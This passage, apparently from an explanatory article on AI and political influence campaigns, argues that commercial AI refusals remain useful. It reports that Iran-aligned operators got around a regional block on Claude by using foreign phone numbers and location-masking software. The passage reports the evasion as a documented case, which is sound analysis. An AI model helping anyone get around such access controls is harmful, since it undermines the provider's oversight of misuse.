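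Refusals by the big companies still matter while their tools are better or more convenient. The magician who cloned Joe Biden's voice used a commercial service. The Iranian state-aligned operators in Anthropic's report used foreign phone numbers and software that hid their location to reach Claude, which is blocked in Iran. They would have had little reason to do this if a free model on their own computers had worked as well. The companies' advantage is greatest for long, automated campaigns and smallest for short letters, which many downloadable models can already write well enough to send to a city council.
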